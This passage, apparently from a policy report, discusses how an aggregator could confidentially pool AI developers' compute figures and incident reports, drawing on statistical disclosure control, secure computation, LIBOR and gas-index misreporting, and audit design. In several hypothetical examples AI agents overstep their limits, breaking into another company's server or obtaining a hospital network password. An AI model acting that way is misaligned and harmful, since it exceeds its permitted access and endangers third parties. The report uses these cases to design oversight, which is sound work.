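| None | 120 | At most 100 units | Nothing |
| Suppression | No figure | Very little, if other figures don't give it away | The whole figure, and usually at least one more |
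| Range | "100 to 150" | At most 130 units | Any change within the range |
| Index number | 125, where the first quarter was 100 | Roughly how fast A grew | The actual quantity |
| Delay | 120, a year late | At most 100 units a year ago | Current information |

Suppressing one figure usually means suppressing others. Suppose the 1,000 units consist of 120 for automated experiments, 280 for other research and 600 for serving customers. If the aggregator hides only the 120, anyone can recover it by subtracting 280 and 600 from 1,000. The aggregator must therefore hide a second figure, such as the 280, and readers learn only that all research used 400 units. In tables with rows as well as columns, protecting one unsafe figure can require suppressing up to three others, according to the Government Analysis Function. Its guidance recommends designing the table to avoid the problem, which here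 would mean publishing a single figure for research from the start. That would still hide the split between automated and other research, which may be what policymakers wanted to know.

A published range can hide a lot of growth. Use could rise from 101 to 149, or nearly 50%, without changing the range. An index shows growth precisely without revealing the quantity, which makes it attractive for compute. It works badly when one firm dominates. A uses three-quarters of the chips in this total, so the index would mostly track A. If the actual total for any one quarter leaked, readers could also convert the whole series back into units.

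Delaying publication protects a figure only because rivals care less about it later. The faster the industry is changing, the more outdated a delayed total will be. If firms doubled their chips every year, a total published a year late would be half the current one.

The same rules work for incident counts, but the counts may be too small to remain useful once the rules are applied. For tables of counts, British statisticians prefer to round each number up or down to a multiple of five in a way that keeps the totals consistent. A rise from 7 incidents to 12 could then appear as no change (10 and 10) or as a tripling (5 and 15).

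### Adding noise

Instead of rounding, the aggregator could add a random number to each total. Differential privacy is a way of saying how much protection the random number gives. It compares two cases, one in which a firm's figure is in the total and one in which the firm is left out. For every possible published result,

probability with the firm ≤ e^ε × probability without the firm

and the same must hold with the two cases swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. If ε is 0, the result has nothing to do with the firm's figure. If ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other, so nobody can learn much about the firm from it, even if they know every other firm's figure.

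Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, showed how much noise a total needs. The noise's average size, ignoring its sign, has to be the largest amount one firm could contribute, divided by ε. If the five developers agreed that no firm's figure could exceed 500 and set ε = 1, the noise would average 500 on a true total of 1,000. The error would exceed 500 in about 37% of releases, and the published total would be negative in about 7%.

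A better formula wouldn't solve this, because hiding whether A is in the total means hiding 400 units out of 1,000. With 5,000 firms averaging 200 units each and the same limit of 500, the noise would still average 500, but the total would be a million, so the error would be only 0.05%. Differential privacy therefore works far better for a census than for an industry with a few large developers.

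The aggregator could choose a weaker promise, such as ε = 10. The noise would then average 50, or 5% of the total, which many researchers could accept. But some results could be about 22,000 times as likely with a firm's figure as without it, so the formal promise would mean almost nothing. The noise might still hinder B in practice, but less so each quarter, because independent errors tend to cancel out when someone averages many releases of a slowly changing figure. The formal accounting reflects this by adding up the ε of every release, so four quarterly totals at ε = 1 can use up an ε of 4 in a year.

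Differential privacy protects a firm against someone who knows every other firm's figure, while the basic p% rule protects only against a rival that knows just its own figure. For five developers, the p% rule with a cautious allowance for public estimates is probably the better choice. It would let the aggregator publish exact totals when they are safe.

### Adding up figures that nobody can see

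In the methods described so far, the aggregator sees every firm's data. A leak, a dishonest employee or a subpoena could expose all of it, however careful the publication rules are. Secure multi-party computation lets several computers work out a total without any of them seeing the figures that go into it.

The simplest method, additive secret sharing, needs only addition. Suppose Firms A, B and C want to total their 400, 300 and 150 units, and three separate organisations each run a server. The arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so 1,400 counts as 400. Firm A picks two random numbers below 1,000, say 713 and 258. It then calculates a third, 429, to bring the sum to 1,400, and sends one number to each server. Firms B and C do the same with their own figures.

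| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum | After wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 713 | 258 | 429 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Firm B | 96 | 540 | 664 | 1,300 | 300 |
| Firm C | 882 | 375 | 893 | 2,150 | 150 |
| Each server's total, wrapped | 691 | 173 | 986 | 1,850 | 850 |

Each server adds up the numbers in its own column and announces the result. The three results sum to 1,850, which wraps to 850, the correct total. Server 1 knows that A sent it 713, but that number is random and can't be used to infer how many chips A has. Even if Servers 1 and 2 pooled their data, they would lack A's third number, which could be anything from 0 to 999, so A's figure could be too. Only all three servers together could recover it. The firms therefore need to trust just one of the three operators to keep its numbers private. They could choose, say, a university, an auditor and the aggregator, in which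 case a court order to the aggregator alone would produce only random numbers.

The p% rule depends on the two largest contributions, which this method hides from everyone. The servers can run the test jointly without revealing the figures, but comparing hidden numbers takes a more complicated procedure than adding them. An aggregator that skipped the test because the inputs were secret could publish a total that exposed A's contribution.

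### Two computations with real companies

Employers in Boston use multi-party computation to measure pay gaps. The Boston Women's Workforce Council runs the project with the mayor's office. The council and Boston University began working together in 2014, according to the university's *BU Hosts Secretary Jones to Mark Workforce Equity Milestone*. Employers sign a pledge to examine their own pay and contribute to a joint measurement every two years.

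Each employer enters payroll data on its full-time staff by job category. The software splits the data into pieces and masks them with random numbers, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023), and the Boston Women's Workforce Council sees combined results. The university houses the council, developed the software and has contributed its own payroll data, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*. The university cannot read other employers' pay data, which addresses an objection they might have to sending it to a fellow participant in an ordinary survey.

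In 2025 the computation covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11% of employees in the metropolitan area. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned, a gap of 12 cents, down from 21 in 2023. With performance pay and other cash included, the gap was 18 cents, down from 30. It also reports that the gap between white employees and employees of colour widened from 27 cents to 31.

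Part of the improvement for women came from a fall in men's pay, including a 40% drop in average performance pay. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the results, said the data did not show why and suggested that employers investigate. An analyst with ordinary access to the payrolls could at least have checked whether a few firms caused the drop. The trend also depends on which employers take part. An earlier round covered 156,000 employees, 14% of the area's workforce, and a gap can narrow between rounds because different employers contributed, even if none changed what it pays.

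Boston shows that companies will submit sensitive data this way over many years, and that the method can grow. The council's first report did not include the pay gap by race, but the next one did (Boston Women's Workforce Council, 2018). Massachusetts has since adopted the technology to collect wage data from employers under a state law, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. But an overall average of 101 organisations is unlikely to reveal much about any one of them, an advantage that a smaller group of AI developers would not have.

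*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes an MIT pilot with a group closer in size to the AI industry. Six large companies wanted to compare their computer security without revealing their weaknesses. They jointly created a key for encrypting data, and each kept its own part of the key for decrypting it. They encrypted their answers and sent them to a server at MIT, which could add the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting a result required every company's part of the key, so any company could block it by refusing.

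The pilot produced the companies' adoption rates for 171 security measures, which let each company see where it lagged behind the group. It also linked the financial losses from 49 security incidents to the measures that had failed. Failures in malware defences, network ports and log handling were among the most expensive.

This is good evidence that a few large companies will share details of incidents and losses if nobody can see their individual answers. It is weaker evidence about security, since 49 incidents are few for 171 measures and one very expensive incident could move a measure to the top of the list. A pilot also does not show whether companies would keep contributing every quarter. A scheme that needs every member's part of the key to unlock the result might be hard to run for years, because it would stop whenever one member lost its part or lost interest. Designers can let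 a smaller group unlock the result, but that group could then also unlock a single company's answers if it obtained them.

### A sealed computer

An aggregator could do the same job on one machine with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor in which a program can work on data that the machine's owner cannot read. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how the hardware works.

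The members agree on a short program that reads their figures, applies the p% rule and releases the total only if it passes. Each member computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The aggregator then loads the program onto its machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that no software can reach, and records the hash of what it loaded.

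Before sending its figure, each member asks the processor for an attestation, a report that contains the recorded hash and is signed with a manufacturer-certified key unique to that chip. The request includes a fresh random number so that the aggregator cannot reply with an old report. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the member encrypts the figure so that only the program can read it, then sends it.

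This approach makes complicated rules easier to apply than secret sharing does, because the program can read and compare the real figures. It also requires only one machine, but it changes what members have to trust.

| Method | What members have to trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | At least one server operator | All the operators collude |
| Shared decryption key, as in SCRAM | The encryption, and their own care with their part of the key | One member refuses to unlock the result |
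| Trusted execution environment | The chip's design, its manufacturer and the program | Someone attacks the chip or forges an attestation |

An attestation proves which program a genuine chip started with, but somebody still has to read the code to check that it does what its users want. The attestation also covers only what the processor measured. Gloria Z reports that a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's private AI system heavily emphasised settings that could change a program's behaviour without changing its hash. The aggregator might keep the minimum number of contributors in a separate settings file. If the hash did not cover that file, the operator could lower the minimum from five to one, and every member would still receive a valid attestation.

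The hardware is harder to check. The aggregator's staff have physical access to the machines, so they could attack the connection between a processor and its memory. Researchers have also found ways to extract protected data with software alone, for example by exploiting how processors predict which instructions will come next, or by changing a chip's voltage until it makes errors that reveal its keys. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws once they know about them, so members would have to reject machines with outdated protection.

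Members cannot remove their dependence on the manufacturer. Anyone who controls its certification keys could produce a valid attestation for any program, even without owning the chip. Customers also cannot inspect how the company designs and makes its processors. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem, although some projects now publish open designs for security chips.

Her main concern is a treaty between states, where a government might pressure a chip manufacturer or spend heavily to break into the hardware. Adding up five companies' quarterly figures is a much easier case, because the program could be short enough for every member to read, it would run on an ordinary processor, and the figures would soon go out of date.

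Raw incident logs would be harder to handle because they stay sensitive for longer and need much more complicated software to analyse. Members would also want a processor from a company with no stake in the results, which might rule out any developer that designs its own chips.

### A secret calculation can still reveal or mislead

Even if the five developers used flawless cryptography to total their chips for automated experiments, without exposing any firm's figure to a server or employee, the total would still be 120. B could subtract its own 20 and conclude that A has at most 100. Cryptography protects the firms' figures from the aggregator, but A's protection from B depends entirely on which totals are released. The calculation therefore has to include the p% rule or something like it, and members have to agree in advance which totals are permitted. Otherwise somebody could request one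 total for all five firms and another for four of them, and subtract to find the fifth firm's figure.

Encryption also hides false figures. If D entered 10 units instead of 100, the servers would add up the numbers correctly and publish 910 instead of 1,000. In an ordinary scheme, the aggregator's staff would notice that D's figure had fallen by 90% and call to ask why. With secret inputs, they would see only a 9% fall in the total, which could have many innocent causes. The software could reject impossible entries, such as a negative number of chips, or flag a large change from the previous quarter. But it could not verify how many units D had, so someone would have to check the figure against D's records before D encrypted it.

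## Checking that reports are true and complete

If Firm D reports 10 units of compute instead of 100, an auditor can compare that figure with D's records. If one of D's agents breaks into another company's server and D doesn't report it, the aggregator has no report for an auditor to check, so the auditor has to search D's own logs for unreported incidents.

False reports are better documented than incomplete ones, because in some markets the firms that supplied the figures also made or lost money on the published result. This was the case for LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, and for US natural gas price indices. Both relied on voluntary reports from competing firms, as an AI aggregator would.

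### How banks could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, was a set of daily interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Many loans and other financial contracts used it to calculate interest. *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (HM Treasury, 2012), the report of an official inquiry, put the value of those contracts at $300 trillion or more.

The rates came from panels of 6 to 18 banks, depending on the currency. According to Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions*, each bank stated the rate at which it could borrow "in a reasonable market size" just before 11 a.m. Each published rate was a trimmed mean, the average of the answers left after dropping the highest and lowest.

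Banks had two motives for giving false answers. Everyone could read each bank's answer the same day, so a bank that admitted to paying a high rate looked weak. Banks' traders also held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR. The UK regulator found that Barclays had acted on both motives. Traders asked the staff who submitted the answers to favour their positions, and managers worried about bad press had the same staff lower the answers. Employees raised LIBOR problems with the bank's compliance department three times, and each time it failed to deal with them.

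An invented example shows how far false answers could move the rate. Suppose the 16 banks on a panel would honestly answer 3.00%, 3.01%, and so on up to 3.15%. The calculation drops the four lowest and four highest answers and averages the middle eight, which gives 3.075%. Now suppose the banks with the highest honest answers send 2.50% instead.

| Banks that send 2.50% | Trimmed mean | Ordinary mean |
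|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.075% | 3.075% |
| 1 | 3.065% | 3.034% |
| 2 | 3.055% | 2.994% |
| 4 | 3.035% | 2.916% |
| 5 | 2.964% | 2.878% |
| 6 | 2.894% | 2.841% |

If one bank lies, the calculation discards its answer of 2.50%, but the rate still falls by 0.01 percentage points. The false answer takes one of the four lowest places, which moves 3.03% into the middle group and 3.11% out of it. On contracts worth $10 billion, that changes the interest by $250,000 each quarter. If five banks lie, the calculation discards only four of the false answers, and the rate drops sharply because the fifth is included.

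Trimming limits the effect of a lie, but a believable lie has as much effect as an absurd one. The single bank would have had exactly the same effect by answering 3.00%, which nobody would have found suspicious.

An AI aggregator could not use a trimmed mean for compute totals. The banks were all estimating roughly the same price, so the calculation could ignore the extremes. Developers' compute figures are added together, so dropping the highest would leave out the largest developer. In the earlier example, Firm A accounted for 90 of the 120 units used for automated experiments. If A reported only half its use, the total would fall to 75. A might be tempted to do that if lawmakers were watching the total while considering rules for automated AI research.

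### Fines, reforms and overturned convictions

The UK regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012, and US authorities fined it $360 million. Fines for a dozen banks and brokerages eventually came to almost $10 billion worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Libor Trader Tom Hayes Wins Bid to Overturn Rigging Conviction*.

HM Treasury's review found that nobody routinely checked the banks' answers against other evidence. Banks did not even have to keep records of the trades behind them. The review recommended that banks:

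- base their answers on actual trades where they could, and on judgement only as a last resort;
- keep records of those trades and regularly give them to LIBOR's administrator;
- separate the staff who sent the answers from the traders;
- audit the process internally every year and hire an outside auditor every two or three years;
- set up procedures for whistleblowers and discipline staff who tried to manipulate the rate.

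It also recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's answer. Daily publication, which was meant to keep banks honest, gave weak banks a reason to lie and helped would-be manipulators predict how their own answers would affect the average. An aggregator that keeps firms' figures secret avoids both problems, but outsiders then cannot spot an odd figure.

The government accepted all the recommendations, but no one, including auditors, could check many of the LIBOR rates because too few trades supported them. The review proposed cutting the number of rates from 150 to 20. By 2017 the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, seriously doubted that even the main ones could last, because banks so rarely made unsecured fixed-term loans to one another. The panels closed in stages between 2021 and 2023. Regulators kept a few rates going by formula, and the last of them was published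 on 30 September 2024, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

Most of the criminal cases eventually failed. Juries convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, in 2015 and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, in 2019, but the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). Hayes's judge had told the jury that an answer influenced by trading advantage could not, as a matter of law, be honest. The Supreme Court held that a bank could often have borrowed at any of several rates, so its answer was an opinion, and was false only if the person who sent it did not believe it. The jury should have decided whether they did.

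The court did not find Hayes innocent. It said a properly directed jury would have had "ample evidence" to convict him. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders and then that of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty. According to Ridley, in *Un tribunal londonien annule la condamnation pour manipulation des taux d'intérêt*, prosecutors charged 20 people, of whom 11 were acquitted, eight have had their convictions overturned and one remains convicted.

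The rulings are a good reason for an AI aggregator to ask about facts rather than opinions. The question "How many chip-hours did jobs with this label use?" has one answer, which an auditor can look up, whereas a firm asked how much compute it used to automate research can choose the most convenient of several defensible answers. Where a firm has to use judgement, the form can include a tie-breaking rule, such as always counting a job as training if it could be either research or training.

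### False trades in the gas market

Many US natural gas contracts refer to a price index that a publisher compiles from trades companies voluntarily report. These reports are supposed to describe actual deals, so a false one is easier to prove than a false opinion about interest rates. In 2002 and 2003, investigators found that traders at several energy companies had sent publishers invented deals, or real ones with altered prices and volumes, to benefit their own trading positions. Dynegy paid $5 million in December 2002 and El Paso paid $20 million in March 2003 to settle charges by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator.

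The penalties gave honest companies a reason to stop reporting, because a company that sent no reports couldn't be accused of sending false ones. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale gas and electricity markets, discussed a safe harbour with the industry in the spring and early summer of 2003. It adopted one that July, as FERC's *Commission Issues Guidelines on Price Indices* (2003) announced.

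Under the policy, FERC presumes that a company reported in good faith and does not penalise it for honest mistakes. To qualify, the company has to show that it adopted and followed FERC's reporting standards, according to FERC's *Staff Presentation* (2020). Under the 2003 standards, staff independent of the trading desk had to send or check the reports, and the company had to keep its records and have its reporting audited every year. The commission also told its staff to monitor how much companies reported and how well they followed the standards (FERC, 2004). Monitoring both was sensible because strict standards could improve the reports but reduce their number.

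Regulators took a different approach to oil prices. In 2012 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published its *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies*, which put the duty of external audit on the agencies that publish prices rather than on the traders who report to them. An agency should keep records for at least five years showing how it reached each price, and an outside auditor should check every year whether it followed its own methods. The audit costs the traders almost nothing, but it cannot reveal a deal that a trader did not report. An AI aggregator could accept a similar audit from the start, so that its members would learn whether it applied the disclosure rules and deleted reports when it said it would.

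### Did audits put companies off?

Companies later reported fewer of their gas trades, and in December 2020 FERC proposed changes to encourage reporting by making it easier. The changes would let companies audit themselves every two years and report only next-day trades or only next-month trades. FERC (2020) also proposed to write the safe harbour into its regulations. It issued a revised policy in 2022.

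FERC apparently thought the audits were part of the problem, but that is weak evidence that they caused the decline. Companies had other reasons not to report. They could use the index whether or not they contributed to it, and staying silent protected them from charges of false reporting. Some may also have had fewer trades to report. An index can only use deals with negotiated prices, so a company that agrees to sell at the index price has nothing to contribute. FERC also proposed several changes at once, so it would be hard to tell which of them had caused any recovery.

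The evidence from LIBOR is also inconclusive. HM Treasury's review predicted that its reforms would impose only moderate costs on banks, but still recommended that the regulator have a reserve power to compel banks to contribute. A voluntary AI scheme would have no such power. Under the earlier decision rule, an audit favours reporting because it makes a hidden incident more likely to surface, but a firm can avoid the audit by not joining.

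An aggregator could soften this by treating anything the first audit finds as a late report rather than a breach. It could also copy FERC's idea of letting companies leave out a whole category. A developer might, for instance, report incidents in internal use but not those in customers' products. That would be much safer than letting developers choose incident by incident, because they could then leave out the worst ones without outsiders knowing.

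### Ways to check a report

No single check catches both false and missing reports, so an auditor would combine several.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample of logs | Unreported incidents; misleading accounts of reported ones | Rare incidents; runs the firm left off the list |
| Compare compute figures with accounts | A total too small for the firm's chips and cloud bills | Chip time assigned to the wrong use |
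| Have an executive sign the report | Little by itself, though the signer has a reason to ask questions | Whatever staff did not tell the executive |
| Read internal incident tickets and compliance files | Incidents that staff noticed and the firm did not report | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Give whistleblowers a way to contact the aggregator | Deliberate concealment | Incidents whose only witnesses are afraid to speak |

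To check a report against the firm's accounts, the auditor starts with how much compute the firm could have used. A developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If it reports 150 million, the auditor asks what happened to the other 66 million. Some chips will have been idle or broken, and the software that assigns jobs to chips keeps records of both. Cloud invoices would reveal rented chips that the firm forgot to count. But the accounts don't show whether a job was training or research, so the auditor also has to pick some jobs and look at what they did. Physical checks on the chips can provide further evidence.

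The Barclays case shows why auditors should read compliance files. The bank's compliance department had heard about the LIBOR problems three times, so an outside auditor who asked for its files could have found the problems without examining any trades. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be the tickets engineers open when an agent does something unexpected. If the developer's engineers opened 90 tickets about agents breaking their limits and the developer reported 10 incidents, the auditor could ask why the other 80 did not count as incidents.

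An executive's signature matters more if the executive has to state how the firm searched for incidents, as well as what it found. An executive can easily sign "We know of no other incidents" if the firm never looks for them. An auditor can check a more specific statement, such as "We searched every log from our security tests and one in ten from internal use."

### How much a sample can find

Suppose a developer ran 1,000 agent tests last quarter, and 50 of them contain an incident it did not report. An auditor picks 60 tests at random and reads their logs. Each has a 95% chance of being clean, so the chance that the auditor finds at least one unreported incident is about

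1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

If only 5 of the 1,000 tests contain one, the chance falls to about

1 − 0.995^60 = 26%

(Both figures are slightly too low because the auditor never picks the same test twice.) To get back to 95%, the auditor would need to read about 450 of the 1,000 logs. A sample of 60 can therefore catch a firm that routinely fails to report, but will usually miss one that hides a few serious incidents.

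The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every incident in the sample. If the auditor catches only half of them, the 95% falls to about 78%. Software could read all 1,000 logs and flag suspicious ones. Anthropic's review of its own transcripts showed that this is practical on a large scale. An auditor would then read some of the unflagged logs to check how often the software missed an incident.

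Sampling riskier tests can make an auditor much more likely to find unreported incidents. Suppose the auditor knows that 100 of the 1,000 tests had internet access and that serious incidents are most likely in those. If all 5 unreported incidents are among those 100, a sample of 60 from them has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. But this sample will miss any incidents in the other 900 tests, and the auditor cannot use it to estimate how many there are. A reasonable plan is to take most of the sample from the risky tests and the rest at random.

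The list of tests can itself be incomplete. If the firm omits 20 embarrassing test runs, no sample drawn from the list will include them. The auditor therefore needs to compare the list with records the firm kept for another purpose, such as logs of which jobs used which chips.

The less likely a firm is to be caught, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If a firm would gain $1 million by hiding incidents and has a 95% chance of getting caught, a penalty of just over $1.05 million removes the expected gain. If the chance is 26%, the penalty has to exceed about $3.8 million. A private aggregator can only impose penalties that its members have agreed to, and US courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the likely loss. The aggregator's strongest sanction may be to announce that a member failed its audit. Expelling the member might hurt the aggregator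 more than the firm, because the aggregator would lose the firm's data.

The scheme should treat mistakes differently from lies. If an engineer misreads a form and reports 10 units instead of 100, the firm should be able to correct the figure without a fine, as FERC's policy allows. The scheme can reserve penalties for firms that knowingly submit a false report or deliberately leave something out.

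### Estimating what nobody found

An audit can also help estimate how many incidents are missing from both the reports and the audit. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches and marks 40 fish, puts them back, and later catches 30. If 12 of the 30 have marks, about 40% of the fish in the lake do, so the lake has about 100 fish.

For incidents, the firms' reports take the place of the first catch and the audit takes the place of the second. Suppose firms reported 40 incidents, auditors independently found 30, and 12 were on both lists. The estimated total is

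40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 42 appear on neither. The aggregator can use the estimated reporting rate of 40% to interpret the trend in reports.

An estimate based on 12 shared incidents is very rough, with a usual margin of error from about 63 to 137 even if every assumption holds. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that reported incidents are no more or less likely than unreported ones to appear in the audit. This is probably false for AI incidents, because engineers and auditors can both easily notice an agent that crashes a server and easily miss one that reads a file it should not have opened.

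Suppose 100 incidents occur, half obvious and half subtle. Firms report 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and auditors find 50% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Reported by firms | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Found by auditors | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| On both lists, on average | 17.5 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 67 |

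The lists are as long as before, but they now share 18 incidents instead of 12, so the estimate from all incidents together is only 67. The aggregator would conclude that firms report 60% of incidents when they report 40%. Estimating the obvious and subtle incidents separately gives the right answer here, but only by assuming that the lists share half a subtle incident. In practice they would share one or none, and with none the formula divides by zero. The aggregator would need several years of data, or a far larger audit, to estimate the number of subtle incidents at all.

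The estimate can also come out too high if the lists overlap too little. This happens when auditors deliberately search where nobody has reported anything, or when staff fail to recognise that two differently worded accounts describe one incident. With only 6 matches instead of 12, the estimated total would be 200. Auditors should therefore draw at least part of their sample without looking at the reports first, and record the time and the system involved so that staff can match the lists reliably.

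### Who can look without breaching the firewall

An auditor checking an incident report has to read logs that the firm never sent to the aggregator, and these may include customers' data, security weaknesses and details of unreleased models. The firm joined partly because the scheme promised to keep such information confidential.

The aggregator's own staff could audit the firms' records. They already know the firms' names, so fewer new people would gain access to confidential information. But the aggregator could then hold many more secrets for an intruder to steal or a litigant to subpoena. If the scheme uses cryptography to hide each firm's figures from the aggregator, an audit by its staff would undo that protection. Attested computation would not replace the audit, because it cannot show whether the figures were true.

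If a firm's internal auditors checked its reports, everything could stay inside the company. FERC's proposal to let companies audit themselves takes a similar approach. The weakness is that internal auditors work for the company they are checking. An outside auditor could partly make up for this by repeating some of their work. For example, if internal staff read 600 logs and reported no missed incidents, the outside auditor could read 60 of them to see whether the staff had overlooked any.

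A regulator would have the strongest powers to check reports but would do the most damage to confidentiality. Under HM Treasury's plan for LIBOR, the regulator could inspect banks' trading records, and the administrator had to refer suspicious answers to it. This suited LIBOR because the benchmark affected millions of borrowers and relied on answers from banks the regulator already supervised. For AI developers, the same arrangement would turn a scheme for learning from incidents into a source of cases against its members, which is how pilots saw the FAA's first reporting programme.

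The best way to check a firm's reports is probably to have an outside auditor read its logs at its offices, on its computers, and take away only a tally. The auditor might tell the aggregator that 60 logs contained 3 incidents, 2 of which the firm had already reported. The aggregator would learn how complete the firm's reports were, but would get no details of the third incident until the firm reported it.

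Auditors usually keep working papers in case somebody questions their conclusions. Here the papers could stay at the firm, while the auditor keeps a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal any later change. A court could still make the auditor testify about what the logs contained, so any law that protects the reports should also cover the auditor. Someone suing the firm could also obtain the papers, although in most cases they could obtain the logs too.

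The aggregator, rather than the developer, should choose the auditor and pay the fee from members' dues, because an auditor who depends on one developer for work has a reason to read its logs generously. Big accounting firms have experience with sampling and confidentiality, but many also sell advice to technology companies, and few have staff who can tell from a log why an AI agent misbehaved. A small group of specialists may be more capable but may also have worked for several developers. Each developer could reasonably ask to reject an auditor who had recently worked for a rival, as long as it could not keep rejecting candidates until it got one it liked.

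The aggregator should apply the same disclosure rules to audit results as to everything else it publishes. If it has only five members, reporting that "one firm failed to report four incidents" would encourage readers to guess which firm it was. A combined reporting rate for all members would reveal less, and researchers need that number more.

### When an auditor finds a crime or a danger

Suppose the auditor finds in a log that one of the firm's agents obtained a password to a hospital's network three weeks ago. The password still works, and neither the firm nor the hospital knows. If the auditor had promised complete secrecy, keeping that promise would leave patients in danger.

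The scheme should set rules for such cases before the first audit. The auditor could tell a named executive at once, and the firm could then have 24 hours to stop the agent and warn the hospital. If the firm failed to do so, the auditor would warn the hospital directly. The warning would include what the hospital needs to change the password and otherwise protect itself, such as the account, the times of access and the files the agent opened. It would leave out the firm's analysis of why the agent did it, so that the analysis kept some protection.

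If the danger has passed, the victim should still hear about the incident, but the firm could have longer to work out what happened. An incident with no outside victim can stay confidential, and the firm only has to file the report it missed. False compute figures are also easy to correct, although the aggregator might need to combine the correction with other revisions so that rivals cannot tell whose figure changed.

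Crime is harder, because an auditor may not be able to tell whether one occurred. If an AI agent broke into a server, for example, whether that was a crime may depend on whether an employee told it to. In the US, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out a procedure for a similar problem in company accounts. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act first tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows. If the act is serious and management does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to notify the securities regulator. If the board does not, the auditor must notify the regulator itself.

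An AI scheme could copy those steps for acts that someone at the firm intended, and use the victim-warning rule for the rest. The firm's executives could come forward before anyone else did, which might make the audit easier to accept. Some firms would still refuse to join, and those with something to hide would have the strongest reason to. But it would be hard to recruit auditors who had to stay silent about a working password to a hospital's systems, and the first such case to become public would probably end the scheme.

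## What firms get back, and the limits competition law sets

Audits and duties to warn victims make a scheme more reliable, but they give firms more reasons to stay out. Most schemes attract members by sharing the pooled results only with firms that contribute data. Banks, chip makers and nuclear utilities have exchanged sensitive information on roughly these terms for decades.

An aggregator's report that goes only to competitors can also help them keep prices high, so competition law limits what the aggregator may send back. Restricting access to members persuades firms to report, but it is one of the features US enforcers find most suspicious.

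### What reciprocity changes

In the earlier example of a serious internal failure, reporting left the firm $0.22m worse off, and it received other members' warnings either way. Now suppose that access to the pool is worth V to the firm, and that the aggregator suspends members it catches hiding incidents. If r is the chance of losing access for hiding this one, the firm reports when

B + qS + rV > λD + h

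r has to exceed 11% if V is $2m, and 55% if V is $0.4m. The higher threshold is hard to reach because a firm that reports its minor incidents looks like a member in good standing. Without an audit, reciprocity mainly gives firms a reason to join and to report something.

Sharing aggregate data only with firms that report works better for compute than for incidents, because a firm that skips a quarterly compute return is almost certain to lose access. However, a firm that submits a false figure still receives the compute total.

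Reciprocal sharing also gives the least new information to the firms that contribute the most. If Firm A has 40 of the industry's 100 incidents in a year, it learns of 60 others from the pool, while Firm E, with 5 incidents, learns of 95. Large developers therefore need some other reason to take part, such as the fear that a disaster at a small competitor would damage the whole industry.

### Banks' losses

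Banks call losses from fraud, mistakes, lawsuits and computer failures operational losses. The largest are rare. If a typical bank has an operational loss of more than €100m once in 20 years, it can learn little from its own records about how such losses happen. Together, 79 such banks would have about four a year.

ORX, a non-profit association owned by its members, has pooled these records since 2002. According to *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*, a news report from the time, its founders based it in Switzerland because of the country's privacy and confidentiality laws.

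ORX's global exchange has traditionally covered losses of €20,000 or more. A separate service for Australian banks has a lower threshold of 20,000 Australian dollars, according to ORX's *Regional Loss Data Services*. Members upload their loss data four times a year, using the categories in ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025). ORX checks the data's quality, then gives contributors benchmarks and an anonymised record of each loss, according to its *Global Banking Loss Data Service*.

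Other firms can buy some of the results. Non-members could pay £1,500 for ORX's *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2024), and a cheaper tier of service, ORX Lite, now includes the full report for firms that do not exchange losses. To get the individual loss records, firms must contribute their own.

The exchange has grown a great deal. *ORX report rounds up loss events for members* counted 36 institutions and 63,554 losses after the first five years. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 losses worth €674 billion. These totals do not show what share of banks' losses reaches the database, and quality checks can catch errors such as a misplaced decimal point but cannot detect losses that banks never uploaded.

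With a monetary threshold, staff can easily tell what to report, which many hospital staff could not. But it would suit AI incidents badly, because near misses cause almost no financial loss. Restoring the dataset from backup, for example, took an engineer perhaps a few hours. A better threshold for AI would be based on what the system did, such as contacting a computer outside its test.

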